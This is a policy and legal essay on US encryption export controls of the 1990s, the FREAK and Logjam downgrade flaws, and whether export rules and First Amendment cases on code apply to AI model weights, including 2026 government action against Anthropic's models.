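American companies that wanted to sell software abroad could weaken its encryption. Netscape's web browser, for example, had an export version with 40-bit keys and a domestic version with 128-bit keys. Both used SSL, the predecessor of TLS. The export version was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but too strong for amateurs.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of an encrypted Netscape session and challenged people to read it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, wrote a program that tried one key after another, and ran it on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers at three French institutions. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and his machines tried about 850,000 a second:

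2⁴⁰ ÷ 850,000 ≈ 1.29 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Doligez found the key after eight days, having searched slightly more than half of the possible keys. The decrypted session was an order from a "Mr Cosmic Kumquat". In his announcement, which a mailing-list user called That Whispering Wolf (1995) passed on in *SSL message broken*, Doligez warned people not to trust the export version with their credit card numbers and noted that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used.

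Another team found the same key at almost the same time. The table also gives later results from a list that the Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton compiled in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Key length | Challenge issued | Average keys tried per second | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | July 1995 | 850,000 | 8 days |
| 40 bits | August 1995 | 4.5 million | 31.8 hours |
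| 40 bits | January 1997 | 28 million | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | January 1997 | 4.8 billion | About 90 days |
| 56 bits | July 1998 | 89 billion | 56 hours |
| 56 bits | January 1999 | 199 billion | 22 hours |

The search times depend partly on luck, since the key may turn up early or late. Even so, a fixed limit on key length clearly gave less protection every year. Such searches did not threaten the domestic version, because its 128-bit key would have taken Doligez's machines about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to find.

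### From the Munitions List to the rules of 2000

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), which set the terms for moving most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules, the EAR. Products designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. In a memorandum on the same subject, the White House (1996) acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption to protect legitimate privacy and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy.

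Exports of strong encryption remained restricted after the transfer. American export law had provisions that let companies argue that a control was pointless because foreign firms sold the same thing, but Clinton suspended those provisions for encryption. He determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information. Officials could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but they didn't have to.

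The order also classified encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather than by any information it might convey, treating a program for encrypting files more like a machine than a textbook. This distinction became important in the lawsuits over whether source code is protected speech.

The Commerce Department took over control of encryption exports at the end of 1996. For two years it let companies export 56-bit products if they planned to develop "key recovery", a way for authorities to obtain a user's key. In July 1998 a machine built by EFF, the digital-rights organisation, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In September the government announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition.

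The department received 1,753 licence applications for encryption in the 1998 fiscal year. It approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, returned 165 without a decision and denied only 13. A company that expected a refusal could weaken its product or not apply at all, so the controls could have had a substantial effect even with few denials.

In 1999 congressional committees approved bills on encryption exports, but the bills went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government changed the rules itself with a policy that took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies still had to submit most products for a technical review before selling them abroad and report some sales afterwards. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's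 *2001 Foreign Policy Report*.

Programmers who published their source code got much more freedom. They could post it online without a review as long as they notified the government at the same time, according to the Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000). They didn't have to check who downloaded it, and even if someone in an embargoed country did, posting it would not count as knowingly exporting it there. But emailing the same code directly to someone in Sudan would have required a licence.

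A second rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 19 October and extended this treatment to object code, the ready-to-run form of a program. The object code had to be free of charge and compiled from source code that already qualified. The rule also let companies ship almost any encryption product to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had submitted it for review. One stated aim was to keep American companies from falling behind European competitors, because the EU had just relaxed its own rules.

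The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which replaced the Bureau of Export Administration, still controls some encryption exports. Companies can classify most ordinary consumer products themselves and export them immediately. They have to submit more sensitive items for review, including high-capacity network equipment, non-public source code and tools for breaking encryption. For many of these items, they must also report their sales twice a year. The general permission to export encryption doesn't cover embargoed countries.

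### Did the controls work?

By the late 1990s, people abroad could choose from many foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits, such as IDEA, a Swiss algorithm with 128-bit keys. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study.

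Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Very few of the products from 1999 were on the new list. Both surveys probably missed many products, so their totals are minimums.

Schneier and colleagues say the earlier survey showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without controls. The number of foreign products also fell from 805 to 546 after the government relaxed the rules, even though encryption was easier to get than ever. Schneier and colleagues suggest that fewer products were needed once people could download them from anywhere.

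The US Bureau of Export Administration disputed the importance of foreign encryption products. It argued that American products were better on the whole and still dominated the world market, and that other countries had export controls too. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equal in average quality. This dispute hardly matters to someone determined to hide a file, because one good program is enough and PGP was free.

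The controls had more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by two agencies that helped run the controls, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying. The study found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. A company could avoid making two versions of a product by selling the one with weak encryption to everybody, including Americans.

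Some foreign companies profited from the US controls. Brokat, a German firm, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a US government advisory committee report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. This account may overstate the harm the controls did, since the committee included industry representatives and Brokat is a single striking example.

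An intelligence agency might see the same delay as a success. If millions of people abroad used 40-bit encryption for several extra years, the NSA could presumably read more of their messages. The value of that is hard to judge because the evidence would be classified. But it seems clear that the controls worked better against people who weren't trying to evade them than against the criminals and hostile governments officials cited to justify them.

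### The flaws found in 2015

Some of the harm from the controls was discovered only 15 years after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s a web server might have to communicate with both domestic and export versions of a browser, so the designers of SSL and TLS included weak "export-grade" options alongside the strong ones. The browser and server chose an option at the start of each connection. Many servers kept supporting the weak options long after anyone needed them.

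In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on connections that used RSA. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, who tracked the flaw, report that someone who could intercept a connection could force a vulnerable browser and server to use export-grade encryption, then break it and read or alter the data. *Attack of the week* (2015) reports a scan of 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trusted, which found that 36.7 per cent still supported export-grade RSA. Most of these sites seemed to belong to large content-delivery companies such as Akamai, but they also included the websites of the White House and the NSA, and the FBI's page for reporting tips. An attack also needed a vulnerable browser, so the scan did not measure the share of connections that could be broken.

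Export-grade RSA used public keys of only 512 bits. To break one, an attacker has to split a 512-bit number into its two prime factors. In 1999 this took researchers more than seven months and nearly 300 machines. By the time of FREAK, a single powerful server could do it in about four days.

The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It affected Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. They first agree on a prime number p and another number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ divided by p. The server does the same with its own secret number b. Each side then raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and divides by p, and both get the same remainder.

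With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, a browser whose secret is 6 sends 8, because 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. A server whose secret is 3 sends 10, because 5³ = 125 leaves 10. The browser then computes 10⁶ and the server computes 8³, and both get a remainder of 6, which becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 10, and must work out one of the secret numbers. That is easy here, but infeasible if p is large enough. Export rules limited p to 512 bits.

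*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it. The signature doesn't cover the server's choice of encryption, so the attacker can change that part of the reply back, and the browser accepts the short prime as part of a normal connection. The attacker then works out the server's secret number and takes over the connection.

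That last step has to be quick, because the browser will eventually drop the connection. But most of the calculation depends only on the prime, so it can be done in advance, and 92 per cent of the popular sites that supported the export option used one of two primes. The researchers spent a week preparing for each prime, using thousands of processor cores at the busiest stage. After that, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4 per cent of those that used encryption were vulnerable, as were 3.4 per cent of all encrypted websites with certificates that browsers trusted.

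In a later talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argued that the export rules had weakened the design of these protocols so much that they harmed people with modern software. Logjam supports this, since the browsers it affected never asked for export-grade encryption themselves. But the government wasn't solely responsible. Website operators could have switched off the old options at any time after 2000, and better protocol design would have prevented an attacker from changing the choice of encryption unnoticed.

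### Are AI models like encryption software?

Like PGP, an open-weight AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and no government can recall the copies. This is one reason to expect export controls on AI models to fail as they did for PGP. Other similarities are weaker, and there are good arguments against the comparison on several points.

The first difference is that the model file is much larger. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and its source code fitted in 12 books. Printing the 15-billion-byte model, with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters on a page, would take 10 million pages, or 20,000 volumes as long as those that the activists took to Norway. But nobody needs to print a model, since a 100-megabit internet connection can transfer it in 20 minutes. Size matters more for a model that its developer has kept private, because the developer can watch for unusually large transfers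 leaving its servers. This monitoring would not catch a file as small as PGP.

Large AI models are harder to run than encryption software. Zimmermann described encryption as "just simple arithmetic" to modern devices, and PGP ran on ordinary home computers. The 7.5-billion-parameter model can also run on one if someone quantises it to 3.75 GB. But a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory just to hold its weights, even at 1 byte per parameter, and that takes 13 AI chips with 80 GB each. A government that can't stop people from copying such a model could still make it hard for them to buy the chips.

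This obstacle may shrink over time. In about 18 months, the time one person with a network of computers needed to find a 40-bit key fell from eight days to 3.5 hours. People can also rent computing power instead of buying it. So the comparison with PGP is fairly good for small models and much weaker for the largest ones, at least for now.

Whether export controls are worthwhile also depends on what people can get elsewhere. In the 1990s the mathematics of encryption was public, and Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP without any funding. Training a powerful AI model takes far more computing power than writing encryption software, so fewer organisations can do it. Foreign companies make capable models, and many publish the weights. But in the British and American tests of cyberattack skills, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models.

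A gap in quality between American and foreign products would matter more for AI than it did for encryption. Once a foreign program encrypts files so well that nobody can break them, a better American program adds little. But a more capable AI model can do things that a weaker one can't, so controls could preserve a real advantage even if foreign models were freely available. Defenders of the comparison could reply that the advantage might last only months, and that American officials also claimed to have the better products in the 1990s. Models already available are good enough for some harmful purposes, such as making sexual images of real people.

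Encryption and AI also differ in who benefits when many people use them. Encryption mainly protects its users and the people they deal with. A bank and its customers are both safer if their connection is secure, and very few people lose anything. This helped the opponents of the export controls, because businesses wanted the same thing as privacy campaigners. An AI model that finds security flaws helps companies repair their software, but also helps criminals attack companies that never used the model.

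Open-weight models have broad benefits too. A hospital can run one without sending its patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study it freely. Encryption can also harm people who never chose to use it, for example by helping someone conceal a kidnapping. Neither technology is purely defensive, and we can't judge from PGP's history whether the benefits of a particular AI model outweigh the harm. That depends on what the model can do and how quickly people can defend themselves against it.

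Encryption software and model weights are both harmless when they sit unused on a disk. Officials in the 1990s controlled encryption because of what people might do with it, and the same reasoning applies to model weights. However, encryption mostly helps criminals hide crimes they would commit anyway, while a model might carry out part of the crime, for example by writing the malware. A supporter of the comparison would say that the law should punish the attack and leave everyone else's copy alone. An opponent would answer that punishment comes too late if the damage is severe and the attacker is abroad.

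A government can also control who possesses an AI model separately from who uses it. People who want end-to-end encryption need the software and the key on their own devices, but an AI company can let customers abroad use a model that stays on its servers. The company can then refuse dangerous requests or close an account. PGP's developer could not do this, and neither can a developer that has published its model's weights.

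The lesson of FREAK and Logjam is harder to apply to AI. Weakened encryption endangers its users because other people can read their data. A less capable export version of an AI model would be less useful to foreign customers, but it wouldn't usually expose them to attack. A closer parallel would be a rule requiring developers to build in a hidden way for the government to control their models, since someone else might find it.

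## Is sending an encrypted model abroad an export?

Under American law, a company in the United States can store a properly encrypted model on a server in most foreign countries without this counting as an export. The law applies when the company gives someone abroad the key, because only then can that person read the model. In the 1990s the government controlled encryption software itself. Today's export rules also treat encryption as a safeguard that lets companies move other controlled files.

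### What counts as an export

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's BIS administers. According to BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a file to Berlin counts, and so does carrying it there on a memory card. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The deemed export rule doesn't cover ready-to-run object code.

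Many exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS gives sensitive items a code, called an ECCN, that determines which restrictions apply.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) lists published information and software as not subject to the EAR. Broadly, something is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer who puts an open-weight model on Hugging Face therefore doesn't need a licence for each download from abroad. Encryption code in electronic form is an exception left over from the 1990s controls and has to meet extra conditions.

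An encrypted copy of a published model is presumably outside the EAR too, since its content is already public. Posting only the ciphertext of a private model would probably not count as publishing it, because nobody without the key could read it. The rules on encrypted files therefore matter mainly for private models, such as a hospital's fine-tuned model or a leading developer's most capable one.

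### The exemption for encrypted files

Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, "sending, taking, or storing" technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions. BIS created this exemption in a rule it issued in June 2016.

It must first be unclassified, which here means that it is not an official secret. Almost any commercial model would qualify.

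The sender must also use end-to-end encryption, which means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and "the means of decryption are not provided to any third party". An ordinary upload to a hosting platform does not meet this condition, because the platform can read the file. A company can meet it by encrypting the model before uploading it and not giving the platform the key. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the exemption also covers a company's own backups.

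The third condition requires the sender to use encryption software or hardware that complies with FIPS 140-2 (a US government standard for encryption products) or its successors, and to manage the keys according to NIST's guidance. "Equally or more effective" methods are also acceptable. Using AES is not enough by itself, because a program can implement it badly.

Finally, the sender must not intentionally store the file in a Country Group D:5 country. These countries are under a US arms embargo and include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Data that only passes through such a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there. The word "intentionally" should also protect a customer whose cloud company moves a copy there without telling them.

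If a file fails any of these conditions, the ordinary definition of an export applies. Storing an encrypted model on a rented server in Hong Kong would be an export to China even if nobody there had the key, although it might not need a licence. One plausible reason for treating storage there differently is that a hostile government could seize the file and try to steal the key later.

The exemption also covers only what the sender has encrypted. The readable header of a CryptoTensors file could reveal sensitive design information about an unpublished model, and the company would have to consider separately whether it could send that information abroad.

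If the file meets all four conditions, a foreign person's ability to copy the ciphertext does not count as an export. BIS added a separate paragraph to make this clear. Without it, a company might have to check the nationality of every technician who could access its encrypted backups.

### Sending the key

The law treats handing over a decryption key much like handing over the model itself. The current text, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.19*, applies to "access information", which covers decryption keys and passwords. If someone would need authorisation to transfer technology or software, "a comparable authorization is required to transfer" the key to it. This applies only if the sender has "knowledge" that transferring the key would lead to an unauthorised release. In the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a sender can't escape the rule by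 avoiding obvious questions.

The person who uses the key also has obligations. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* requires the same authorisation for any act that causes a release, including a release to oneself, as for an export. Someone who finds a key and decrypts a controlled model could therefore break the rules even if nobody meant to send them the model.

Suppose an American company encrypts its private 15 GB model, stores the file on a rented server in Ireland, and later wants an engineer in India to work on it.

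| Step | What the other party can read | Is authorisation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The company encrypts the model in the United States | Nothing | No |
| It uploads the file to the Irish server | Ciphertext | No, under § 734.18(a)(5) |
| The server company's staff copy the file | Ciphertext | No, under § 734.18(c) |
| The engineer in India downloads the file | Ciphertext | No, under § 734.18(a)(5) |
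| The company sends the engineer the key | Whatever the key opens | Yes, if sending the model itself to the engineer would need it (§ 734.19) |
| The engineer decrypts the model | Plaintext | Yes, on the same basis (§ 734.15) |

The company can't avoid the rule by sending the key first and the file afterwards, because it would still be handing over the key knowing that the engineer was about to use it.

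The engineer is the intended recipient, so giving them the key doesn't break the condition that no third party can decrypt the file. A key server run by an outside company might break it, since that company could probably decrypt the model too. Running the model on the Irish server would also be different from storing it there, because the server would hold the weights in plaintext while running it.

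A separate paragraph of § 734.19 covers software licence keys, which let a customer start or keep using a program. BIS controls these keys in the same way as the program. If the customer later goes on the Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign organisations, each new key can need an export licence even if the original sale didn't. The rule might also apply to a seller whose software requests permission each time a customer loads an encrypted model. That seller could cut off a newly listed customer by refusing further keys.

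A state that intercepts the file can't tell from the ciphertext whether it contains a controlled model, so it has little reason to regulate ciphertext transfers in general. It can instead require the company to know who will receive the key and to keep records. This works best with companies that want to obey the law, because a 32-byte key can travel in a text message or on a slip of paper, and an official is no more likely to notice it than to recognise the encrypted model.

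### Are weights technology or software?

The provisions on encrypted files and keys apply to "technology" and "software", and weights fit neither term well. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, but a safetensors file contains only numbers that a separate program uses. Technology means information needed for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. Weights are information in some sense, but nobody can learn how to build anything by reading them.

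The difference could matter to an American company with foreign employees. Giving weights to a foreign colleague in California is a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code. The difference matters less for keys that a company sends abroad. Akin Gump's *BIS Changes EAR Regarding the Provision of Keys to Unlock Object Code* explains that the EAR use "release" in two senses, and that the sense that applies to keys includes object code as well as source code.

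Weights might be neither software nor technology. BIS stated in 2016 that, with one exception, information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. On that reading, a company could send its weights anywhere unencrypted. Relying on that reading would be reckless, because BIS has already claimed authority over weights.

### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The E in the code stands for technology, so BIS was in effect classifying weights that way.

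That threshold excluded small models. As a rough guide, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 7.5 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6.8 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 1 per cent of the threshold.

Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, companies would have needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have presumed against granting one outside a short list of allied countries, according to a July 2026 article in National Law Review. The rule also extended the control to some weights trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips, so a foreign company could have needed an American licence for a model it had trained in its own country.

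The rule exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes this to the difficulty of containing a model once it has been published. The exemption was consistent with the wider treatment of published material, but it let a developer free even a very powerful model from the control by publishing it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. But BIS did not delete the text, so the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the promise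 not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, as the National Law Review article recounts.

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The order to Anthropic

By then the Commerce Department had restricted two models without using ECCN 4E091. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

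Both models ran on servers that customers reached over the internet. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

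The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR let BIS require a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach foreign military intelligence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He acknowledged other departments had not formally reviewed it, but said this kind of letter didn't require their review. The committee's top Democrat objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

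On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 1 July that the controls were over. Fable 5 gradually returned to general use. But the government had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and Anthropic still had to coordinate with officials before offering it to foreign partners.

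### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a customer abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's server and, as Reddie points out, may never leave the United States. The customer only sends a question and receives an answer, so it is hard to identify a "shipment or transmission" of the model. The deemed-export rule doesn't fit easily either, because the customer sees neither the source code nor the weights.

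BIS used to reason similarly about cloud computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access to technologies such as AI chips, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. The bill has not become law. BIS's advice was about computing power, though, and a hosted model gives the customer something more specific.

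The government's supporters can point out that a foreign hacker who wants working attack code doesn't need the weights if a hosted model will write it. Some answers could also contain controlled technology, and sending those abroad might be an export under the ordinary definition. But this is a better argument for controlling particular answers than for banning every foreign user, including those with harmless requests.

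Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether what is exported is the weights, the act of producing an answer or the capability itself. This distinction affects how the law treats passwords. A decryption key lets its holder read the weights, so § 734.19, the rule on access information, clearly applies to it. A password for a hosted model only lets its holder ask the model questions, and the rule was not obviously written for that. If officials treat use as an export anyway, they will need to control the password, and encrypting the weights will make no difference.

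Companies that build on hosted models would then have to check their own users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an internal tool could cause a deemed export by passing a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, even if the employee didn't know which model the tool used. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) calls the controls "unprecedented". The quick retreat from the controls has left the legal question open.

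### The rules in December 2026

The EAR no longer have a separate category for model weights. The November rule focuses on chips instead, and exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Published weights remain outside the EAR, but private weights can still need a licence because of who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them. The Commerce Department can also send another letter. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested in his July testimony that BIS could restrict a model if its developer didn't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release.

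The American company in the example could therefore probably send the key to its engineer in India without a licence, as long as neither the engineer nor the intended use raised a specific concern. If a letter like Anthropic's arrived the next day, the encrypted file could probably stay on the Irish server, but the company would have to stop giving foreign staff the key. The company could not take back a copy the engineer had already decrypted.

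## Do the encryption cases protect the publication of model weights?

No American court has decided whether model weights are speech. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s gave some protection to source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Weights are much harder to read, and courts have let the government restrict even readable code because of what it does. A developer who challenged a ban on publishing weights could cite these cases, but would need to argue more than that code is speech.

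The lawsuits relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. It limits only the federal and state governments. Hugging Face is a private company, so it can refuse any file, and courts in other countries apply their own laws on free expression.

### Four cases about code

In the earliest case, Phil Karn challenged the export ruling on a disk of encryption code. According to his *Amended Complaint*, officials had decided in March 1994 that the printed book, including more than 100 pages of source code, needed no licence for export to any country. The State Department later explained that it controlled the disk because people could turn its text files into a working program "with little effort".

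In March 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington ruled against Karn. The judge treated the code as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, a test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning a draft card. Under this test, the government can restrict something partly expressive if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judge thought that limiting the spread of encryption met the test. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, so Karn's case has little authority today.

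Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, the source code and a set of instructions in English, and the State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three appeal judges agreed with him. (The Ninth Circuit is one of the federal appeal courts, most of which cover a group of states and bind only the federal courts there.)

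The two judges found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, partly because people who need an official's approval tend to censor themselves. In 1965 the Supreme Court set out three safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech needs. Any delay must be short and fixed, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress anything. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

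The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The judges replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function. They gave no opinion on object code.

This decision has no legal force, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake) to challenge them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department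 of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him in 1997 that the export rules covered four of his five programs. He did not need a licence to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need one for an electronic copy.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court said that judges should consider the code's function only when they apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction. The government then has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will reduce them. The court did not decide whether the export rules met this test,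 because the government had just changed them. Its holding on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

The last of the four cases involved a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, posted its source code and object code online, and film studios sued him under a law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code could be speech, since a programmer could learn something from either. It still upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not anything it expressed. The decision remains binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is probably the most useful of the four to a government that wants to restrict weights, because it shows that a court can uphold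 a ban even if the banned file is speech.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts with a 3D printer. Some of these files are designs, not source code or object code in the usual sense, so the disputes about them may be a better guide to weights than the encryption cases.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend federal export restrictions on the gun-printing files while Defense Distributed's lawsuit continued. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that a later settlement did not end the company's legal troubles. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state except registered or licensed manufacturers.

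The company challenged that law too, and lost on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The three judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court must look at the type of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, what it is for and what it communicates, if anything.

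This test is harder to satisfy than the one in *Junger*, where the possibility of expressive use was enough. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison with music because playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can perform a task without expressing anything. It also noted that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

Defense Distributed had described its design files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. A safetensors file also stores information and does not run by itself. The judges acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. But they did not decide whether the files were speech, because the company had not explained what each file was or did, and had turned down a chance to add the details. The decision binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania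 and Delaware on which test to use, but leaves open whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code.

The Supreme Court may now take up the question. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition that the appeals courts disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further evidence that it is expressive. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to on 24 September. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

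None of these courts considered weights, so the last column of the table is an inference from their reasoning.

| Decision | When code counts as speech | What this could mean for weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (withdrawn) | When experts in the field use it to express ideas | The publisher would need evidence that researchers communicate through weights |
| *Junger* | When it is source code | Little direct help, since weights are not written in a programming language |
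| *Corley* | When a programmer could learn something from it | Weights might qualify, but the government could still restrict them for what they do |
| Third Circuit (2026) | When the facts show an expressive use | The publisher would have to explain what the file communicates, and to whom |

### Can anyone read weights?

The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are not speech because their main use is to make a machine do something. He compares a short program for creating a small model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert can't understand the list of numbers by reading it. (He also writes that Bernstein's case ended in a settlement, which the Clearinghouse's account contradicts, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

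The Third Circuit's later decision strengthens his position. Both he and the court draw on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. If an act became speech whenever somebody could learn from it, almost everything people do would be speech. The judges also pointed to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, although they are full of information. Weights are arguably similar, because most people download them to run the model, not to study them.

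The best argument for protecting weights is that researchers learn from them, although they need software to do it. Thakur and Khoury, for example, could tell from the weights that CodeLlama descended from Llama 2. Other researchers may also need a model's weights to check what its developer has published about it. One reason the judges in *Bernstein* gave for protecting source code was that other cryptographers could compile it and test the result, so publication can have scientific value even when the idea can't be read on the page.

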